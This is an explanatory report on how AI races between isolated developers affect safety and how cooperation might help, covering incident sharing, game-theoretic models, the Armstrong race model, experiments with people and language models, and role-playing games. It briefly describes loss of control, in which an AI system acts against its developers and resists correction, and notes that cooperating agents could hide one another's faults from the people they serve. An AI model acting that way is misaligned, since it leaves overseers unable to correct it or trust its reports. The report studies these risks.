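# Isolated and cooperative AI development: how the risks differ

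## What isolated and cooperative AI development mean

In isolated AI development, companies or countries build artificial intelligence without sharing safety information or agreeing on limits. In cooperative AI development, they share safety information, follow common rules, agree on how fast to go, or run a project together. The difference matters for safety because testing a system, correcting its faults and delaying its release all take time and money. A developer that fears a rival will get ahead in the meantime has a reason to do less of all three. Developers are in a race when each goes faster for fear that another will finish first.

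Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave an early account of this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at the AI company OpenAI. They argued that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing in research. For example, two developers can both promise to test their systems for dangerous behaviour and still compete for customers, staff and ideas.

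The contest is closest at the frontier, the level of the most capable AI systems, released or not. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, led it in late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gave the top score to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI level with Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 models came first in the user votes in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The best model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on Raschka's measure, though developers may hold stronger models in private.

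### From secrecy to a joint project

Several steps lie between full isolation and full cooperation, and each asks a developer to give up roughly more than the one before.

A secretive developer keeps its methods, test results and accidents to itself. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that racing encourages secrecy because rivals can copy any idea they learn of. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. Secrecy also keeps the public from judging the risks. There is also a safety argument for secrecy, since a terrorist cannot use a method that only the developer knows.

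A developer that publishes its research lets everyone use it without asking for anything in return. Publishing a better test for deceptive behaviour, for example, may make rivals' systems safer. Publishing a model's weights, however, spreads the capability itself. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect the open release of highly capable models to make biological weapons easier to develop.

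By sharing incident reports, developers can let others know what went wrong, or nearly did. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects this to keep other companies from repeating the mistake. But *FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of how developers handle reports of flaws in their models, found little evidence that they pass these reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of them. One obstacle to sharing is that a report can expose trade secrets. To address this, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a dedicated sharing organisation, with methods for anonymising reports and controlling who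 sees them.

Common safety standards require a developer to change what it does as well as what it discloses. Companies agree on the tests a model must pass and may run them on one another's models. Felstead thinks this would expose blind spots peculiar to one company. Enforcement probably matters. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and is backed by a government regulator. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme, has no such backing and a poorer reputation. They suggest that the regulator may explain the difference.

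In a stronger form of cooperation, companies could agree on pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Felstead lists another form, in which companies promise to pause only if a model crosses a danger threshold. American antitrust law may deter companies from making either promise, because an agreement among competitors to limit output can look like a cartel.

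In a joint project, the parties pool researchers and computing power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024) describes two possible versions. A Frontier AI Collaborative would be an international partnership to widen access to advanced AI, and an AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers and supply them with computing power. A joint project to build the strongest systems would end the race among its members, but it would give a small group control of those systems.

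These steps don't have to happen in order. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that many kinds of cooperation are largely independent, so two governments that publish nothing could still agree to limit their largest AI projects.

### Companies, states and AI systems

The steps apply to both companies and states. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing information. Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, agreed to share information, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a wider network of institutes could build on that agreement.

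The third level is the AI systems themselves. An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, and the World Internet Conference defines a multi-agent system as several interacting agents that may divide up work, adapt to one another or compete. Agents can work without knowing about one another, report errors, follow a common protocol or act as a team. Cooperation at this level has both benefits and risks, because agents that can check one another's work can also hide one another's faults from the people they serve.

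A developer can cooperate at one level and compete at another. All six of those Forum members are American, and the US government's AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Allied companies may therefore share test results with one another while their governments try to beat China. Members of such an alliance cooperate with one another but develop AI in isolation from the country left out, and closer ties among them could give that country more reason to hurry.

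Other arrangements include both states and companies. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, an essay collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military AI systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones. The cartel would leave most civilian competition alone. Whether a developer counts as cooperative therefore depends on who its partners are and what they agree on.

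### Four kinds of risk

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Their agenda sorts the possible catastrophes into four kinds, which this report uses under slightly different names.

Loss of control happens when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Barnett and Scher consider this the default outcome if anyone soon builds AI that far surpasses people, and they think human extinction would probably follow. Misuse is catastrophic harm that people cause with AI, on purpose or through carelessness, for instance with a biological weapon.

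Conflict between states means war between great powers over AI. It could begin before anyone had built the system in dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state has an incentive to attack first if it expects its rival's AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

Concentration of power means that a government, a company or a small group gains control that nobody else can check. Barnett and Scher use a wider category, lock-in, which covers any harmful values or conditions that become permanent. Their example is a stable global dictatorship.

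A remedy for one of these risks can leave the others untouched. For example, making AI systems reliably obedient would deal with much of the first risk, but a dictator or a terrorist could use an obedient system as easily as anyone else.

The table gives Barnett and Scher's ratings of four arrangements. They are claims to be tested.

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | Conflict between states | Concentration of power (lock-in) |
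|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies compete under light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| The US government races in a single national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Rival states slow one another by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| States jointly build the means to halt frontier AI, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, not experimental results, and the policy they rate best, the halt, is the one their institute promotes. They also assume in rating it that it would take effect, though they count difficulty of implementation among its drawbacks. The ratings don't simply favour cooperation. The national project rates low on misuse, since one closed project can keep dangerous models from spreading. The halt rates no better than "mid" in the last column, perhaps because an authority able to stop AI work everywhere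 would itself be hard to resist. The table doesn't rate incident reports or common standards.

Specialists in international security disagree about the conflict column. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, murky period before AGI, when states misjudge one another's abilities and intentions. On that view, a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because rivals cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed, but a race gives competitors a strong motive for secrecy.

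### Public goods and free riders

Almost everyone would gain from a lower risk of AI catastrophe, yet developers may spend too little on reducing it. Economists explain such cases with the idea of a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) says a public good has two properties: one party's use leaves no less for others, and nobody can shut others out. A stable climate has both. Ocean fish have only the second, since each catch leaves fewer for the next boat, and a satellite network has only the first, since its owner can refuse access.

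Protection from a runaway AI system, like a stable climate, benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. If a company holds back a model for six months of testing, it alone bears the losses from the delay. A rival that does no testing still benefits from the lower risk, which makes it a free rider. If every developer hopes to ride free, total spending on safety falls below the level that all of them would prefer.

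Some parts of safety work escape this problem. Incident reports shared only among members of an industry body are like the satellite network, because access to them is a reason to join. But outsiders, who may need the warnings most, don't receive them. Blomquist and colleagues also describe an exception in which a state with enough resources and enough at stake may pay for a public good whatever others do, because its own share of the benefit covers the cost.

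### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, can describe the developers' problem more exactly. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Once both are at the same shop, neither gains by leaving alone, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The theory does not predict which of the two the friends will reach.

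Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which two developers, A and B, each choose to slow down or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each of them 2, when both would get 3 by slowing.

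Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong and end with an assurance game, which game theorists also call a stag hunt.

| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best by copying B. If B slows, A gets 5 by slowing and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. There are two equilibria, as with the coffee shops, and both developers prefer the one in which both slow.

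The tables differ in three payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe. They lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may never gain a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, they raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, mostly because of the benefits cooperation could bring. The last change gives A a reason to slow. With only the first two, racing and slowing both give A 3 if B slows, and racing still gives more if B races, so A never does worse by racing. Anyone who doubts that cooperation would deliver those extra benefits can therefore accept the rest of the argument and still choose to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how likely states are to cooperate to the extent required.

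Trust matters much more in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues give the general rule, which is to compare the average payoff of each choice, weighted by the probability *p* that the other party will cooperate. With the numbers in the second table, slowing gives A an average of 5*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing is better once *p* exceeds one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, A prefers to race even when certain that B will slow, so no value of *p* makes slowing better. The figure of one third is only an illustration, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose their numbers only to show an order of preference.

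In the assurance game, inspectors who can prove that B has slowed may be enough to keep A from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, A still does better by racing even with that proof, so the parties also need a penalty. If developers in the first table were fined 1.5 for racing, racing alone would yield 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and a mutual race would yield 0.5 each, still more than the 0 from slowing alone. This fine would turn the dilemma into an assurance game. A fine above 2 would make slowing the better choice whatever the other developer did.

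The game that real developers face depends partly on what they believe. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states that are nearly level tend to race, but if they think losing control would be harmful enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. The 93-day gap of December 2026 is small enough to favour a race. Roussel and colleagues also cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that fear of losing control is growing, which would favour a pause, though a poll of citizens is weak evidence of what a government would give up.

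## How competition between separate developers lowers safety

In the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, each developer has only two choices, to slow or to race, but real developers have a range of options. A company can test a model for six months, six weeks or not at all, and its choice affects both its chance of finishing first and the chance that its system goes wrong. A developer's safety-performance trade-off is the speed or capability it gives up to make its system safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects that trade-off, and several later models build on it.

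### The Armstrong model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each also chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because nobody switches their systems on.

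A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. The second team therefore compares two payoffs. By overtaking, it gets just under *s* − Δ, the chance that its own, less careful system works. By staying behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, the value it puts on the leader's success multiplied by the chance of that success. Staying behind is at least as good when

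(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

A leader with a lead of Δ chooses the highest safety level it can without losing, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is at least *e*.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a small lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the chance of disaster is 87.5%. The second team could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.025, but its expected payoff would then be slightly less than the 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 it gets by staying behind. At the same enmity, a leader with a large lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader takes full precautions.

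Nobody in this race wants a disaster or misjudges the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach this equilibrium in small steps, as each cuts its precautions in response to the others. In the model's extreme case, two exactly level teams take no precautions, which makes disaster certain. This implausible result comes from the assumption that the smallest advantage in score wins the whole race, which later models relax.

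### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities vary at random. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 2. On this scale, going from no precautions to full ones sets a team back by 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
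|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column. When capabilities are public, having more teams makes it more likely that the top two are close in capability. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of five teams has a one-in-five chance of winning. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, so a team with a one-in-five chance has less to lose by cutting precautions than a team with an even chance.

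However, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. With capabilities from 0 to 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Other economic models differ on whether adding competitors raises the risk. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied players who compete through an activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. By contrast, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending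 from safety to speed and raises the risk. Together, these models support the claim that rivalry is dangerous more strongly than the claim that additional rivals increase the danger.

Lowering enmity reduces the risk whenever the risk is above zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology or merging teams into joint projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing is then less bad because the winner keeps less. Suppose the companies pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well, so they regard such a donation as only 20% as bad as a disaster. Under the paper's formula, an enmity of 0.8 then has the same effect as one of 0.44, and the leader with the small lead of 0.1 raises its safety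 level from 0.125 to 0.225. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such profits might also gain the power to break its promise.

Counterintuitively, a careless team is more likely to win when teams know each other's capabilities. When teams know only their own, a strong team can take precautions and still expect to do well, so a careless winner must be a weak team whose rivals are all even weaker. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts precautions if it sees a rival close behind, and this situation is more common than every team being weak.

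Complete ignorance of capabilities is never riskier than public or private knowledge of them, and public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 42% risk when capabilities are public and a 56% risk when they are private. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers in late 2026 know much more, at least about the models their rivals have released.

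The argument applies to knowing how strong rivals are, not to sharing incident reports or safety methods. However, a test result shared for safety reasons may also reveal how far along a developer is.

### Races that luck can decide

In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, the chance that a state wins is

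1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *d* is its lead in score and *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead counts. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50.

In an indecisive race, a state gains little by cutting corners, so both states stay careful. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, and it also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart may feel less pressure to race, while states that learn they are close may cut their precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' worked example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. Below that, secrecy is more dangerous because states can't discover that one of them is already far ahead.

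Whether openness about capabilities would make an AI race less intense depends partly on how much a small lead matters. A company that finishes three months late can usually still sell its product, but a government that expects the first advanced AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would see much more at stake in the same delay.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was possible. Spending rose, and the United States carried out the Trinity test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The early part of this history fits the model better than the end, because the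 project's scientists had calculated that such a fire was improbable, and Germany, the feared rival, had surrendered two months before the test.

The missile example has a similar weakness. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 the Americans, who had 40 missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000, so most of the build-up came after the fear of being behind had gone.

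Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled a race in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. This is closer to AI development, where several companies train and release powerful systems on the way to stronger ones. They found that both states become less careful as the loser's precautions matter more to the overall risk. Safety is then partly a public good, so each state can rely on the other's precautions and take fewer of its own.

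### Laggards and cheaper safety

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states whose technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, or it can deploy either a powerful version or a weaker one that it understands well enough to use more safely.

In this model, a close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the finish. Level runners can hope to win honestly and a runner far behind gives up, but one who is only somewhat behind may see a shortcut as the only chance left. When enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, the shared risk therefore falls if that state catches up. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to win even by taking risks, it waits, and the shared risk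 rises if it catches up.

Safety research can increase the chance of disaster by making states more willing to deploy dangerous systems, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. Suppose a state can deploy a powerful system with a 30% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance. It judges 30% too dangerous and deploys the weaker system. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 15%. The state now thinks the extra power justifies the risk and switches, so the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 15%.

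Once a state is already using the powerful version, further safety improvements reduce the risk, because it has nothing more dangerous to switch to. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner, since they are willing to deploy powerful systems that are still quite unsafe. A small safety improvement is more likely to backfire among friendlier rivals. A developer that shares a safety method therefore has some reason to ask the recipients for a promise about how they will use it.

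### When a safety rule helps

Requiring every developer to take precautions has a drawback, though it seems the obvious remedy. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied when such intervention is needed, using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others.

In one analysis, the effect of competition on safety depends on how long the race to develop AI lasts. If the race is short, developers who ignore safety take over. Some developers may follow a policy of being careful only as long as their rivals are, but this makes no difference because there is too little time for retaliation to hurt. If the race is long, the same policy can keep developers careful without a regulator, even when unsafe work is hard to detect, so a rule would add little except delay.

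The size of the risk also matters. Suppose that in a simplified short race, unsafe developers reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but an unsafe winner loses it with probability *p*. If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive 1.5 times as fast, but developers keep only a share 1 − *p* of them. Developers do better this way than if everyone were safe when 1.5(1 − *p*) is more than 1, that is, when *p* is below one third. A safety rule would then slow progress whose benefit to developers outweighs the risk.

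Above one third, developers would all do better if all were careful, yet each may still prefer to be unsafe. Compared with a full prize won at the safe speed, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 1.5(1 − *p*) | 0.75(1 − *p*) |

A developer that thinks both kinds of rival are equally likely adds up each row and compares the totals. It chooses caution only if 0.5 is more than 2.25(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above about 78%. When *p* is between 33% and 78%, a rule would make the developers better off, but they would be unlikely to follow it on their own. Above 78%, self-interest may be enough to make them cautious.

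These thresholds count only the developers' own losses. If a disaster also kills people who had no share in the prize, a rule is justified at a much lower risk than one third.

### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people into a race of this kind. They recruited participants online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without knowing the other's choice. A safe move added 1 to a player's progress, while an unsafe move added 1.5 and gave a slightly higher immediate payoff.

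The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk, which Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90%. A loser kept the small sums from each round and faced no setback.

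From the second round on, players made the unsafe choice 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but they were not. The researchers also could not predict a player's choices from how much risk the player had accepted in an earlier gambling task. They added the 10% condition only after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

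The pay-offs help to explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the harshest condition, two players who are always safe get 59 points each, 9 from the rounds and half the prize. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the whole prize and runs only a 10% risk of a setback, for an average of about 99 points. So even in this condition, a player could gain by being slightly unsafe against a careful rival. In the mildest condition, two players who were always unsafe averaged about 61 points each, slightly more than two who were always safe.

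The strongest pattern was that an unsafe move was more likely if the opponent had made one in the previous round. In one of the statistical models, the odds were about 2.3 times as high. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads from one developer to another, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their main predictions had failed. When they used the type of analysis they had registered in advance, the pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

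The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had been safe in the previous round, players who were further behind made more unsafe choices. That result was barely below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded each player's first move (p = 0.113). After their own unsafe move, players who were further behind made slightly fewer unsafe choices, perhaps because unsafe moves put players ahead.

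The experiment also had no condition without a rival, so it doesn't measure how much more careful people would have been alone. It shows that people in a race tended to respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a larger team that included Fernández Domingos and Han gave the same game to language models (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, *Humans Are More Diverse*). They also extended it to three, four and five companies. In each race, copies of the same model played all the companies. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices, with the human results from the second round on for comparison.

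| Player | Companies in the race | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2 | 100.0 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 2 | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 4 | 21.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
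| GPT-5 nano | 5 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2 | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 5 | 80.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 |

The three Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed their play. Two Claude models also played the two-company race. One of them, Claude Opus 5, was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. None of these results match the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han had built for the game. With its standard settings, it predicts unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk. People's play did not match these predictions either, and Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the model to the human results only by assuming a lot of random behaviour.

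Only the two OpenAI models played against more than one rival. GPT-5.4 nano was unsafe a little over half the time with one rival and more than 80% of the time with two, but the extra rival may not explain the increase, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies rose from three to five, and each figure for these larger races rests on only ten races.

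More fundamentally, the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Unsafe choices also rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when Pham and colleagues described the company's chief as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. The figures may therefore reflect how each model responds to a prompt more than how competition affects a developer.

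### The simulation games

Role-playing games can include more of what real developers do, such as negotiation, spying and war. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), three organisers of a game called Intelligence Rising describe 43 sessions they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Sessions usually had 8 to 12 players, but those at conferences had 20 to 60. Players formed teams that represented technology companies and governments, mainly the American and Chinese governments. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in or were training for AI development or governance.

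When research was public, the company teams almost always began to race. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in their own plans. American and Chinese companies usually sided with their own governments, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI.

Several teams often reached that level in the final turn. Each then rolled dice to find out whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. This resembles the version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model in which the loser's precautions also matter.

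Cooperation was possible but difficult. Governments usually brought it about, either by partnering with companies or by taking them over. Players often cheated on agreements to slow down, and agreements they made hastily near the end of a game tended to break down into cyberattacks or fighting. Good endings almost always required coordination. Players had the best chance when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several game years and agreed on ways to check one another's work.

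However, these are the organisers' recollections, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game, decided what happened when players tried something new, and wrote the paper. Some results follow from the rules. For example, the organisers designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. The games are therefore better evidence of how a race could unfold than of how often one would end badly.

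### What games with small stakes can show

The 56% figure from the online experiment is not an estimate of how often a real company would cut corners, because the stakes were so different. The race was worth about £2 to the winner, while a chief executive deciding whether to delay a model may have billions of dollars, a career and other people's lives at stake. There is no obvious way to correct the figure. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but a real developer also has less reason for care, because most of the victims of an AI disaster would be outsiders, whereas an unsafe winner in the experiment bore the whole loss.

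Small games are more useful for testing whether a proposed cause can work. The participants were strangers with no national loyalties or history of conflict, and their taste for gambling did not predict their choices. They still chose the unsafe move more than half the time, and more often after a rival had done so. That counts against the view that only unusually reckless people would take part in a dangerous race.

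Neither experiment tested cooperation, although the same method could. The players could not talk, make binding promises or agree to slow down together, all of which real companies and governments can at least attempt. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns in later experiments. Adding a group with no rival would be just as valuable, because it would show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. Companies' behaviour under pressure, including cases where they relaxed their own safety rules, is a better guide to the size of the effect among real developers.

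## When rivals slow down without an agreement

In the Armstrong model, teams choose their precautions once and then learn who has won. Real developers can watch one another and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked whether this ability to watch and respond could keep two profit-seeking companies at a safe pace without a contract or regulator. The answer depends mainly on how dangerous it is to go too fast and how soon each company can see what the other is doing.

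### Two companies and a safety level

Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which it can change at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety level also rises, at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. This level represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, and marks the most capable AI that people can handle without risk.

While both companies are at or below the safety level, there is no risk of disaster. Once the more capable company is above it, there is a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The less capable company's position doesn't affect this risk. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

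Until a disaster occurs, a company with capability *A* facing a rival with capability *B* earns a profit of exp(α*A* − β*B*). Its profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, but α is larger than β, so both companies earn more when they advance together.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How fast a company's profit grows with its own capability | 2 |
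| β | How fast its profit shrinks with its rival's capability | 1 |
| *g* | How fast the safety level rises | 0.5 |
| *r* | Discount rate, or how fast future profit loses value to the company | 3 |
| λ | Effective hazard | 0.9 |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard can rise as capability gets further ahead of safety, so a race can become more dangerous as it goes on. The effective hazard summarizes this changing risk as a single number. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth exactly as much to a company as it is under the actual hazard.

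Suppose both companies start with capability equal to the safety level. If both pace, meaning here that they advance at speed *g* and never exceed the safety level, capability grows at 0.5 and each company's profit grows at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. With a discount rate of 3 and no risk, the stream of profits is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 times the starting profit. If both race instead, profits grow at 1, but the hazard of 0.9 acts like extra discounting. The stream is then worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1), or about 0.345 times the starting profit, so both companies would rather pace.

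### When restraint is stable

Pacing can be unstable even when companies prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both companies always race. In the other, a company that is behind races until it catches up, the leader chooses when to wait for it, and both pace once they are at the safety level. A pattern is stable if it is an equilibrium whatever the companies' positions in the contest. Two cut-offs determine which patterns are stable.

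The lower cut-off, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the extra growth in profit that both companies get from racing together instead of pacing. It is 0.5 in the example. If the effective hazard is below this cut-off, mutual racing is worth more than mutual pacing. Each company can also guarantee itself at least the value of mutual racing by racing, because its rival can't go any faster. Of the two patterns, only mutual racing is therefore stable.

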